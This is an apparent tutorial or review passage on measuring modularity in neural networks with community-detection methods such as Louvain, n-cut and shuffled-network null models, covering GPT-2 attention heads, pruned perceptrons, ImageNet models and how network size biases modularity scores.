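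Louvain is fast because the gain from moving a node into a group depends only on the node, the group and the edges between them. Blondel and colleagues used it to divide a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also tested it on artificial graphs, each with 128 nodes in four known groups. It put 98 per cent of the nodes in the right group when each node had about six links to other groups, but only 67 per cent when each had about eight. Louvain is therefore less reliable when groups have many links between them, as they seem to in many trained networks.

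### The resolution parameter and rival divisions

Many programs include a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the chance term:

*Q_γ = (1 / 2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − γ d_i d_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)*

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary Q. A higher γ increases the penalty for putting two nodes in the same group, so it produces smaller groups, as Lambiotte (2010) explains in *Multi-scale Modularity in Complex Networks*. In the toy example, one big group scores best when γ is below about 0.18. Grouping the nodes into the two columns scores best at γ = 1, but at γ = 3, splitting C1 and C2 off from their columns improves the score. None of these settings is correct for every graph. The ordinary Q also favours groups of a certain scale, so it can miss small groups in a large graph (the resolution limit). Scores from different settings of γ can't be compared directly.

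Even with γ fixed, many different divisions usually score almost as high as the best one. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) argues that the number of high-scoring divisions can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. This would explain why so many quick methods do well at maximising Q, but it also makes the best division very hard to find. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) points out that two algorithms can return very different groups with similarly high scores, although it treats this as a reason to be cautious with Q rather than to abandon it.

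A high Q is therefore better evidence that a graph has groups than that the algorithm found the right ones. Louvain's result depends on the order of the nodes, so researchers can test the groups by running it again with a different order. Lambiotte also recommends changing each edge weight at random by 10 per cent and checking whether the groups stay the same.

Some recent work on language models includes such checks. The preprint *Router Prior Bias* (2026) applies Louvain to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. The more often the router picks two experts together, the stronger the edge between them. The study sets γ to 1, repeats the analysis with four random seeds and tries the related Leiden algorithm, but its main results come from a single seed.

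### A real case: the attention heads of GPT-2

Wang used the Louvain algorithm to group the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. Each of the 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers has separate scores for queries, keys and values, which gives 28,512 possible links.

To decide which of these links to keep, Wang compared each link's score with those of other links of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart, using the median of those scores and their typical distance from it. Comparing the scores with random orientations would have been too lenient, because nearly half of them are well above the level expected from random orientations. Wang then used a standard statistical procedure to keep the links that stood out most, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. This left 1,051 links.

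Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have removed 61 per cent of the links, because the strongest scores inflate the standard deviation, which makes those scores look less exceptional. A different robust measure of spread gave almost the same graph, with 987 links, all but one of which were among the original 1,051.

Two heads share an edge if at least one of their three possible links survived, and the edge's weight is the number of surviving links. Of the 144 heads, 133 form one connected component with 717 edges. Wang ran Louvain on this component with γ = 1 and found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283.

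If each community's share of the total edge weight matches its share of the heads, about 21 per cent of the weight would fall inside the communities by chance. A Q of 0.283 would then mean that about half the weight is inside the communities and half is between them. These communities are much less separate than the toy's columns. Telling whether 0.283 is high for a graph like this one would require comparing it with Q for shuffled networks.

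Wang repeated the division with ten random seeds. Nine runs produced five communities and one produced six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. Wang then compared the groups using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two divisions agree on whether a pair of nodes belongs together. The index is corrected for chance agreement, so identical divisions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Compared with the first division, the other nine scored 0.84 on average and 0.67 at the lowest. The communities are therefore broadly stable, but a fair number of heads change communities between runs with almost the same Q.

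All five of the model's induction heads, which copy earlier text, were in the same community in every run. In the first run, this community had 30 heads. When Wang froze the outputs of these heads at their average values, the model lost 94.7 per cent of its ability to copy from earlier in a text, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of heads matched by layer. The algorithm had no information about what any head does, so this is good evidence that at least one of the communities is more than an artefact of the method.

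### Why Louvain can divide layered networks wrongly

The chance term in Q assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but in a weight graph only neurons in adjacent layers can be. For example, the toy's chance term includes an expected weight of 0.14 between A1 and C1, which cannot share an edge. In each column, half of the expected weight is on pairs like this one or on a neuron paired with itself.

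This makes long, thin modules look too weakly connected. Suppose the toy had six layers instead of three, with the same weights. The two columns would still have a Q of 0.41, but cutting each column in half between the third and fourth layers would raise Q to 0.48. An algorithm that maximises Q will therefore choose four short pieces over two complete columns. The n-cut for two groups doesn't have this problem, because it is lower for the columns (0.18) than for a division into upper and lower layers (0.40). But the researcher has to know that two is the right number of groups.

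Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) encountered this problem in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to move around a grid. They gave each neuron a position and penalised connections according to their strength and length, which encouraged the networks to form separate modules for movement along different axes. The modules were clearly visible in diagrams and ran from input to output, but standard Louvain split them into pieces that covered only some of the layers.

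The input layer caused a second problem. An input such as the target's position often connects strongly to many neurons in the next layer. Louvain tends to group the input with all of them, even when they belong to different modules in later layers.

Soligo and colleagues changed the method in two ways. First, they left out the input neurons, ran Louvain on the rest, and assigned each input to the group it was most strongly connected to. They did this for the weight graph and for a second graph built from correlations between the neurons' activations. Second, they merged neighbouring groups in the weight graph as long as each merger raised the sum of two scores. One was isolation, the weight inside a group divided by the sum of that weight and the weight crossing the group's boundary, averaged over the groups. For the toy's columns, isolation is 2 / 2.4, or 0.83. The other score was the adjusted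 Rand index between the weight-based groups and the correlation-based ones. A single group would have perfect isolation, so they set its isolation to zero to keep the algorithm from merging everything.

Averaged over three tasks and eight strengths of the penalty, isolation rose from 0.72 with standard Louvain to 0.92 with the modified version, and the index rose from 0.31 to 0.63. These gains are partly built in, because the merging step maximises the same two scores that the team used to judge the result. More convincing evidence is that disabling the modules found by the new method mostly suppressed movement along one axis. But the networks were tiny and trained to be modular, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large network trained normally.

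A more direct solution would be to change the chance term to allow only the connections that the architecture permits. Lambiotte similarly suggests, for graphs in general, a chance model that connects only nearby nodes, which should make Q depend less on the size of the whole graph.

The problem is less serious for graphs that allow edges between distant layers. In Wang's graph, a head can connect to 132 of the other 143, all except those in its own layer, and every community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. Correlation graphs don't restrict edges by layer. The restriction is most severe in the weight graph of a deep perceptron, and adding layers makes it worse. If standard Louvain finds more modules in a deeper network, it may only have cut the same columns into more pieces.

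## Testing a score against shuffled copies of the network

A clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any network with uneven weights. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, it can draw the boundaries between groups wherever the weights are small. A good score could therefore reflect a real division into parts or just a wide spread of weight sizes. To tell which, a researcher can randomly shuffle the weights and score the network again.

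### How the test works

Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with a null model, a randomised network that shows what score would arise without the structure of interest. Their null model is the within-layer shuffle:

1. Put the entries of each weight matrix in random order, without moving any weight to another layer.
2. Turn the shuffled network into a graph and run the same clustering algorithm with the same number of groups.
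3. Record the n-cut, and repeat with new shuffles at least 50 times.
4. Compare the trained network's n-cut with those of the shuffled copies.

In a convolutional network, they shuffle the edges between channels, which amounts to changing which two channels each slice of a filter connects.

The second step matters because even a random network can have a Q well above zero. The algorithm searches each network for the best groups it can find. The chance term in Q doesn't correct for this search, because the term gives the weight expected inside a fixed set of groups.

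The result can take the form of a rank. If *r* out of *n* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the usual estimate of the p-value (the probability that a random arrangement would do as well) is *(r + 1) / (n + 1)*. With 50 copies, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or just under 0.02. The other common form is a z-score:

*z = (n-cut of the trained network − mean n-cut of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' n-cuts*

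A negative z means the trained network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies are on average. Filan and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative clusterability. Absolute clusterability is higher when the n-cut is lower, while relative clusterability depends on how the n-cut compares with those of the copies.

### The toy network fails

The six-neuron network from the previous section has an n-cut of only 0.18, but it wouldn't pass this test. Each of its two weight matrices contains two weights of 1 and two of 0.1. There are six ways to arrange them in each matrix, so the whole network has 36 equally likely arrangements. These are the n-cuts of the best division into two groups:

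| Lowest n-cut | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6 |
| 0.23 | 8 |
| 0.62 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 4 |
| 1.04 | 2 |

Four of the six best arrangements have two columns like the original, though the columns may cross over between layers. In the other two, one middle neuron connects strongly to both neurons in the first layer and the other to both neurons in the last layer, so the groups are the two ends of the network.

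A random shuffle matches the original score one time in six, which is above the conventional cutoff of one in twenty. The z-score is about −1.2. The toy network does have columns, but it is so small that they could easily have arisen by chance.

Suppose each column had two neurons in every layer instead of one, with weights of 1 inside the columns and 0.1 between them. The n-cut would still be 0.18, but only about one in 790,000 arrangements would reach it (210 of about 166 million). The columns would be no more separate than before, but the evidence for them would be very strong. Ranks and z-scores measure how unlikely a score is to arise by chance, so in a large network even a very slight tendency to cluster can produce an extreme rank or z-score.

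### What each comparison holds fixed

Within-layer shuffles are one of several possible baselines:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a better score than the baseline would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Layout and rule for setting the starting weights | Training made the network more clusterable, perhaps only by making its weights uneven |
| Within-layer shuffle | Layout and the exact set of weights in each layer | The positions of the weights matter |
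| Shuffle of non-zero weights only | All of the above, plus which connections survived pruning | The positions of the large and small weights matter, beyond the pattern left by pruning |
| Degree-preserving random graph | Each node's total edge weight | Nodes connect in groups, beyond what their totals would produce |

The last of these is the configuration model, which supplies the expected connections in Q. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (2026) contrasts it with a simpler random graph in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected. The paper also divides the difference between the observed and expected connections by the standard deviation under the null model, because Q alone doesn't show how much random graphs vary.

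A degree-preserving graph ignores layers, the same flaw that made Louvain's results misleading in the networks of Soligo and colleagues. The within-layer shuffle keeps the layers but not each neuron's total weight. If a few neurons in a trained network have many large weights, shuffling scatters those weights across the layer, so a difference between the network and its copies could come partly from these hubs rather than from separate groups. None of the four baselines preserves both the layers and the totals.

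### The 2020 results

Filan and colleagues ran the test in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of their work that they later replaced. They trained multilayer perceptrons on three sets of small images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 photographs, which they shrank and converted to greyscale. They trained ten networks for each dataset and training method, pruned each network, divided it into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

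| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of copies | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Their weights were also clearly not in random positions, but the arrangement made the networks harder to divide. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98 per cent for MNIST, so this result may not hold for networks that have learned their task well.

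Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. The MNIST networks trained without dropout had much lower n-cuts, but so did their shuffled copies, at 2.04. About nine-tenths of the reduction therefore came from the sizes of the weights, including the many zeros left by pruning, and about a tenth from their positions. For Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the positions accounted for nearly half of the reduction.

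The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". An n-cut of 2 for four groups means that, on average, half of a group's connection weight leads out of the group. Even in the best row of the table, the average share is 43 per cent.

### The 2021 results

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the team used 12 groups and 50 copies for most experiments and tested many more kinds of training. Here are some of the results for pruned perceptrons:

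| Training | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST with a penalty on squared weights | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST with a penalty on absolute weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
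| Random images, labels not learned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, labels memorised | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST with groups planted before training | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |

The last row shows that the test can detect modules. Before training, the team assigned the hidden neurons to ten groups at random, weakened the connections between groups and strengthened those within them. Much of this structure survived training and pruning, with no loss of accuracy. The ordinary networks are more clusterable than their shuffled copies by a much smaller margin than these networks are.

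The random images show that training alone doesn't create clusters. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels couldn't learn the labels and ended up no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. But all ten networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 such images memorised every label and passed the test, so clusters seem to develop as a network learns. These ten were about as clusterable as networks trained on MNIST, even though random labels have no natural sub-tasks. Passing the test therefore can't show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

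The memorised random images also partly address the problem of hubs. In MNIST, the pixels near the edge are almost always black, so they may end up with unusual weights, which shuffling would spread over the other pixels. Random images have no such border, and the networks trained on them passed the test too. Other kinds of hub could still contribute to the score.

Pruning could explain the result by leaving a clusterable pattern of connections. To check, the team shuffled only the non-zero weights. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed connections in a pattern that favours clusters. But the trained networks were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the remaining weights mattered too.

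An untrained baseline can also mislead in the other direction, as it does for networks trained with a penalty on absolute weights. Their n-cut of 10.06 is close to that of an untrained network, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. The penalty probably leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, so shuffling the weights often creates small groups that are almost cut off from the rest.

Absolute and relative clusterability also diverged when the team penalised networks for being hard to cluster. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of a small perceptron from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14, so much of the apparent gain must have come from the sizes of the weights. After pruning, the penalised networks scored 5.51 against 6.31 for their copies, and seven out of ten passed the test.

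In another experiment, each image showed two digits side by side. Some networks had to add the two digits and give the last digit of the sum, which they could do by processing each half separately. Others saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. After pruning, the addition networks had an n-cut 0.72 below that of their copies, while the gap for the naming networks was only 0.11. We would expect this if clusters reflect separate computations. With clothing instead of digits, though, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35.

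The effect disappears when the number of groups is set to two. None of 40 pruned perceptrons then beat all 320 of their copies, and on average they scored no better than the copies.

### Convolutional networks

The pattern was much less consistent in convolutional networks. The team trained small networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. None of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Without pruning, every network trained with a penalty on squared weights did, with an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25 on MNIST.

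For CIFAR-10, the team used a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. With dropout and pruning, all five networks passed, with an average n-cut of 6.34 against 7.98 for their shuffled copies. Without either, the networks averaged 8.19 and their copies 3.82, so the trained networks were much harder to divide than random arrangements of the same weights.

*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis that covers this work, describes trained networks as "typically" more clusterable than untrained ones but only "often" more clusterable than networks with the same weight distribution.

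### Do the ImageNet networks show an effect of size?

Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each one with 100 shuffled copies. Five beat every copy, and Inception-V3 beat 99. The percentage gaps and z-scores below follow from the published averages and standard deviations:

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of copies | Gap | z-score |
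|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% | −22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% | −8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | −2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% | about −57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% | about −60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% | −5 |

The number in a VGG or ResNet name is the number of layers with weights. Deeper ResNets have much lower n-cuts, which means they score as more clusterable. But the n-cut of their shuffled copies falls even more from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, and by almost exactly the same amount from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50, so the layout and the sizes of the weights can account for the whole change. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six networks. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture, and its shuffled copies score nearly as well.

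Larger ResNets look more modular than smaller ones when relative clusterability is measured by z-score, but less modular when it is measured by percentage gap. ResNet-18 has the largest percentage gap in the table but the weakest z-score. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have very small gaps, but their z-scores are very large because their shuffled copies all had almost the same n-cut. The published standard deviation for both is 0.001, so rounding could put either z-score anywhere from about −40 to below −100.

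There is also only one network of each kind, so we can't tell how much either measure would vary between training runs. Even the ResNets differ in more than depth, because ResNet-50 uses a different building block from the two smaller ResNets.

Comparisons with the smaller networks are weaker still, because the images, architecture and training all changed with size. VGG-16 gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Only one of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, a penalty on squared weights and no pruning beat all its shuffled copies, while the ImageNet version, which had a similar architecture, passed easily. The ImageNet results show that relative clusterability isn't confined to small perceptrons, but they can't show whether it grows or shrinks with size.

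### Transformers

No one appears to have published a repeat of the within-layer shuffle test on a transformer. The closest equivalent is Wang's test, which compares pairs of attention heads with randomly oriented versions that keep the strength of each direction a head reads or writes. In an untrained model with the same shape as GPT-2, about 2 per cent of pairs were well above this chance level, compared with 47 per cent in the trained model.

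This test examines one pair of heads at a time. Training could strengthen many pairs without arranging the heads in groups, so the result doesn't show whether the communities in GPT-2 are more separate than expected by chance. Wang gives no Q for randomised graphs.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity (Q) develops during training in a language model whose architecture is related to the transformer but different from it. A positive Q alone is weaker evidence of groups than a comparison with shuffled copies. The model's graph also has a heavy-tailed distribution of connections, in which a few neurons have far more than the rest, so an ordinary shuffle would destroy these hubs along with any groups.

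A fair test of GPT-2's communities would need shuffled graphs that keep the number of edges at each layer distance and the number for each head, not just the total. Layer distance matters because heads eight or more layers apart are about twice as likely to share an edge as heads in neighbouring layers. Louvain would also have to search each shuffled graph for communities from scratch.

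## How network size changes the score by itself

Two networks organised in the same way can get different scores because one is bigger. N-cut fell by almost half from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, but it fell even further in the shuffled copies. We can see how this happens in an artificial network where we know the right groups at every size.

### A ring of identical groups

Suppose a network has *k* groups of five nodes, and every node links to the other four in its group. Each group, called a clique, has ten links. One more link joins each clique to the next, so the cliques form a ring with 11*k* links in total. Ten of every eleven links are inside a clique, however many cliques there are.

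Dividing the nodes by clique gives

*Q = 10/11 − 1/k*

As cliques are added, the share of links inside them stays the same, but the share expected by chance, 1/*k*, shrinks because each clique is a smaller part of the network. Q therefore rises from 0.81 with 10 cliques to 0.90 with 100, even though each clique is connected exactly as before.

The n-cut of the same groups is *k*/11, so it rises from 0.91 to 9.1, and the larger ring looks less modular instead of more. The result reverses again if researchers always use 12 groups, as Filan and colleagues did. Each group is then a stretch of neighbouring cliques with only two links leaving it, however long it is, so the n-cut falls from 1.09 with 12 cliques to 0.11 with 120.

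Dividing n-cut by the number of groups keeps the score for the true cliques at 1/11. Q can be corrected in a similar way, by dividing it by its upper limit. For *k* equal groups this limit is 1 − 1/*k*, and McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) prove in *Modularity and random graphs* that it also holds for unequal groups. The corrected Q is 0.90 for 10 cliques and 0.91 for 100. Both corrections assume that the algorithm finds the true cliques, but an algorithm that maximises Q won't find them in a large ring.

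### The resolution limit

If we merge neighbouring cliques in pairs, Q becomes 21/22 − 2/*k*, which is higher than the Q of the true groups whenever *k* is above 22. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset work through a ring of 24 cliques, where the true groups have a Q of 0.8674 and the pairs have a Q of 0.8712.

Merging two groups raises Q whenever there are more links between them than expected by chance. For two neighbouring cliques in a ring of *k* cliques, the expected number is 22/*k*. With 10 cliques that is 2.2, so the single link between them is fewer than expected. With 100 cliques it is 0.22, so merging the two cliques raises Q. Adding nodes elsewhere in the ring therefore changes how the algorithm groups the ten nodes in these two cliques, an effect called the resolution limit.

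The merged groups keep growing with the ring:

| Cliques in the ring | Q of the true groups | Cliques per group in the best division | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.809 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 24 | 0.867 | 2 | 0.871 |
| 99 | 0.899 | 3 | 0.939 |
| 1,000 | 0.908 | 10 | 0.981 |

A researcher who ran a perfect algorithm on these rings would conclude that larger networks have larger modules, and would be wrong.

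Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* gives a rule of thumb that a module is most likely to hide smaller ones if it has about √(2*L*) internal links or fewer, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. Wang's graph of GPT-2's attention heads has 717 edges, so this threshold is about 38 if we ignore edge weights. Eight heads can have at most 28 links between them, so a tight group of that size could easily go undetected inside a larger community. In a graph with 100 times as many edges, the threshold would be about 380.

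Raising the resolution parameter γ would keep the cliques apart, but a larger ring needs a larger γ. This works only because the cliques are all the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that when groups vary widely in size, a low γ merges the small ones and a high γ splits the large ones. In some of their test networks, no value of γ recovered the groups, even though other methods found them easily. The Constant Potts Model, which replaces Q's chance term with one fixed density for every pair of nodes, avoids the resolution limit under a standard definition of that limit. But *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that this definition doesn't capture the whole problem. The researcher also still has to choose the density.

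Dense weighted graphs may be less prone to this merging problem. Good and colleagues also tried a version of the ring in which each clique spreads the weight of its two outgoing links evenly over all the other cliques. The weight between any two cliques then shrinks as the network grows, just as the chance term does, and merging cliques never raises Q. An unpruned weight graph, where connections between groups are numerous and mostly small, is probably closer to this version than to the original ring. However, Q for the true cliques is the same in both versions, 10/11 − 1/*k*, so it still rises with network size.

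### More groups, more rival divisions

Merging the wrong groups also lowers Q less in a larger network. With *k* groups of equal size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. In the ring of 24 cliques, choosing separately whether to merge each of the 12 pairs gives 4,096 divisions, all with Q between 0.867 and 0.871.

High-scoring divisions of the same real network can differ in important ways. Good and colleagues sampled such divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes. Almost half of the disagreement between the divisions came from their two largest modules. Another run of the algorithm could therefore change the percentages in a statement such as "the largest module contains 30 per cent of the heads in the small model and 15 per cent in the large one".

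They conclude that researchers shouldn't compare networks by the highest Q found for each. Their example is the graph of 118 million web pages that Blondel and colleagues divided, which has a Q of at least 0.984. A score that high may mean only that the graph is very large and very unlike a random one.

### Random graphs with few connections

Q can also be high when there are no groups. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, gives the example of a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, so a node has about four neighbours on average. A random division into seven groups would put about eight links inside each group. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that, by chance, the best division typically has about 36 links inside each group. This puts 63 per cent of all links inside the groups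 and gives a Q of about 0.49.

The average number of neighbours per node, *d*, affects Q most. McDiarmid and Skerman describe three cases for large random graphs. When *d* is at most about 1, the graph falls into small pieces and Q is close to 1. When *d* is higher but doesn't grow with the graph, Q stays some way from both 0 and 1. When *d* grows with the graph, Q falls towards 0, roughly in proportion to 1/√*d*. A recent upper bound on Q is 3.06/√*d*, which is 0.31 for 100 neighbours and 0.03 for 10,000.

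*Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions on how links are distributed among nodes, every graph has a Q of at least the order of 1/√*d*. A graph with few connections per node therefore has a fairly high Q whether or not its connections were placed at random, so luck may not be the best explanation for the score.

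This bears directly on GPT-2. Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for a random graph with *S* nodes:

*Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S)(2/d)^(2/3)*

Later theory replaced the power of 2/3 with 1/2 for large graphs, but the formula fitted the original simulations well. The main component of Wang's graph has 133 heads with about 10.8 neighbours each, for which the formula gives a Q of 0.27, close to the 0.283 of Wang's communities. The estimate is rough because it ignores edge weights, layers and unusually well-connected heads, but it suggests that the communities' Q is not evidence that they exist. The evidence for them comes from the ablation of the induction heads' community and from how stable the groups were between runs.

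### Correcting with random graphs

Comparing each network with randomised versions of itself helps correct for the effect of size. *Quantifying community evolution in temporal networks* (2024) does this with z-scores, because sparser snapshots of a changing network tend to get a higher Q.

As with n-cut, though, z-scores for Q tend to be more extreme in larger networks. For any fixed division into groups, the share of links inside the groups varies between random graphs by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of links. If Q exceeds chance by the same amount in two networks, but one has 100 times as many links, the larger network's z-score will be about ten times as high.

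The plain gap between Q and the random average changes less with network size, at least for the ring. The random average rises from about 0.42 for 10 cliques to 0.54 for 99, according to Guimerà's formula. The best Q rises by almost the same amount, so the gap is 0.39 for the small ring and 0.40 for the large one.

The search for the best division into modules has to be equally thorough for every network, including the random ones. Dormann and Strauss (2013), in *Detecting modules in quantitative bipartite networks*, planted modules in 840 simulated networks with two layers of nodes, the same structure as a single weight matrix. Size affected Q more than noise or the number of modules did. Their algorithm was worse at dividing the larger networks, and they suspected it had stopped searching too early. On a real network of 25 plants and 79 pollinators, the same algorithm found a Q of 0.18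 in about a minute and 0.30 in several hours.

Ma and Barnett developed a correction that needs no simulated graphs. It is for networks with positive and negative weights, such as correlation graphs before anyone squares the correlations. In *The Asymptotic Distribution of Modularity in Weighted Signed Networks* (Ma and Barnett, 2020), the raw score for two groups is the total weight within the groups minus the total weight between them. If the weights are pure noise with a variance of 1, the highest score found by the usual eigenvector method grows roughly as

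*4n^(3/2) / π*

where *n* is the number of nodes. That is about 1,300 for 100 nodes and 1.3 million for 10,000. They subtract a term computed from the leading eigenvector and divide by *n*. For noise, the result then approaches a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51 at any size.

Scores approach that distribution slowly as networks grow. Even with 5,000 nodes, simulated scores exceeded the predicted median only 36 per cent of the time, so Ma and Barnett add a further correction, which they still consider inadequate for small networks. Only the noise level is independent of network size. If the weights within two equal groups are higher by a fixed amount than those between them, the normalised score of a large network grows roughly in proportion to its number of nodes. Like a z-score, the normalised score can be used to test whether groups exist, but it doesn't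 measure how separate they are.

Some researchers instead keep the same density, meaning the same share of possible edges, in every graph. Q's random level still varies, because it depends on the number of neighbours each node has. Suppose we keep the strongest 10 per cent of the possible pairs of heads in two Pythia models. A head in Pythia-410M would have about 37 neighbours. Pythia-1B is larger but has a third as many heads, so each would have about 12. By the 1/√*d* rule, a random graph for Pythia-1B would have a Q about 1.75 times as high as one for Pythia-410M. Keeping the average number of neighbours equal would remove most of this difference, though not the effect of having more groups.

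The chance term can also be inaccurate in dense graphs. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* notes that the usual formula is valid only if no node has more neighbours than the square root of the number of nodes. For Wang's graph that limit is 11.5, barely above the average number of neighbours, 10.8, so the best-connected heads must exceed it.

### The scale and spread of edge weights

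Multiplying every weight in a network by 100 doesn't change Q, because the factor cancels. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (Silva, Kojaku and colleagues, 2025) found that it can still change whether Q appears significant. The standard way to randomise a weighted network treats a weight of 7 as seven single links and shuffles them. If the weights are decimals, the researcher first multiplies them by a large constant to get whole numbers, then divides by it after the shuffle.

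The random graphs become more alike as the constant grows, because each contains more single links. Multiplying by 1,000 instead of 10 narrows the spread of their scores about tenfold. With a large enough constant, any score would count as significant. Neural network weights are decimals, and they are usually smaller in wider networks, so using one constant for all sizes would make the test stricter for some sizes than for others.

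Silva and colleagues avoid the problem by randomising in two steps. They first shuffle which nodes are linked, keeping each node's number of links, and then draw a new weight for each link from an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the two nodes' totals. In four real networks, the spread of scores no longer depended on the constant. The within-layer shuffle used by Filan and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it moves existing weights without splitting them.

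The spread of the weights affects whether an algorithm can find groups at all. *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks* (Radicchi, Silva and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with two equal groups, in which each node has *K* neighbours on average. If all weights are equal, an algorithm can do better than guessing only when nodes have, on average, over √*K* more neighbours inside their group than outside it. If the weights follow an exponential distribution and don't depend on the groups, the difference has to exceed √(2*K*).

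| Average neighbours | Share inside the group needed, equal weights | Share needed, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| 256 | 53.1% | 54.4% |

A weak division that is invisible when each node has 16 neighbours is therefore detectable when each has 256. If an algorithm finds modules in a wide network but not in a narrow one, the two could still be equally modular. A difference in the distribution of weights could have a similar effect. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that replacing weights with their logarithms or ranks may help by reducing the influence of very large weights, but they haven't tested this.

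Keeping the signs can also make groups harder to detect. If the groups differ only in how many links they contain, and positive and negative weights are almost equally common, that difference must be very large for the groups to be detected. This is a reason to use absolute weights, unless the signs themselves distinguish the groups. The theory doesn't account for layers or groups of unequal size, so its percentages won't apply exactly to a trained network.

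### Width, depth and number of heads

"A larger model" can mean wider layers, more layers or more attention heads, and each changes the graph differently.

| What increases | Weight graph of a perceptron | Graph of attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Width | More neurons per layer, each with more connections | Same heads, but less overlap between random directions |
| Depth | More neurons, with about the same number of connections each | More heads, and more layers for each head to connect to |
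| Heads per layer | Does not apply | More heads, each with more possible partners |

Depth can raise Q in a network with no modules. A perceptron with layers of equal width and identical weights has no columns, but an algorithm can still group neighbouring layers into blocks. The best division into blocks has a Q of 0.22 with 5 layers of neurons and 0.56 with 17. The width makes no difference, because each layer acts like one node in a chain. Guimerà and colleagues found that a long chain of *S* nodes has a Q of about 1 − 2/√*S*, which approaches 1 as *S* grows, even though a chain has no communities.

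Widening a pruned perceptron lowers Q instead. If 10 per cent of the weights survive, a neuron between two layers of 256 has about 51 connections, and one between two layers of 1,024 has about 205. If layered graphs follow the 1/√*d* rule, the random level of Q is half as high in the wider network. A model that grows in both directions could therefore get a higher or a lower Q with no change in its organisation.

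### Which comparisons are defensible

Raw Q is safest for comparing networks with the same layout, such as two training runs of one model or two checkpoints from one run. The researcher still has to build the graphs the same way, with the same number of edges, and check that the distribution of weights hasn't changed much.

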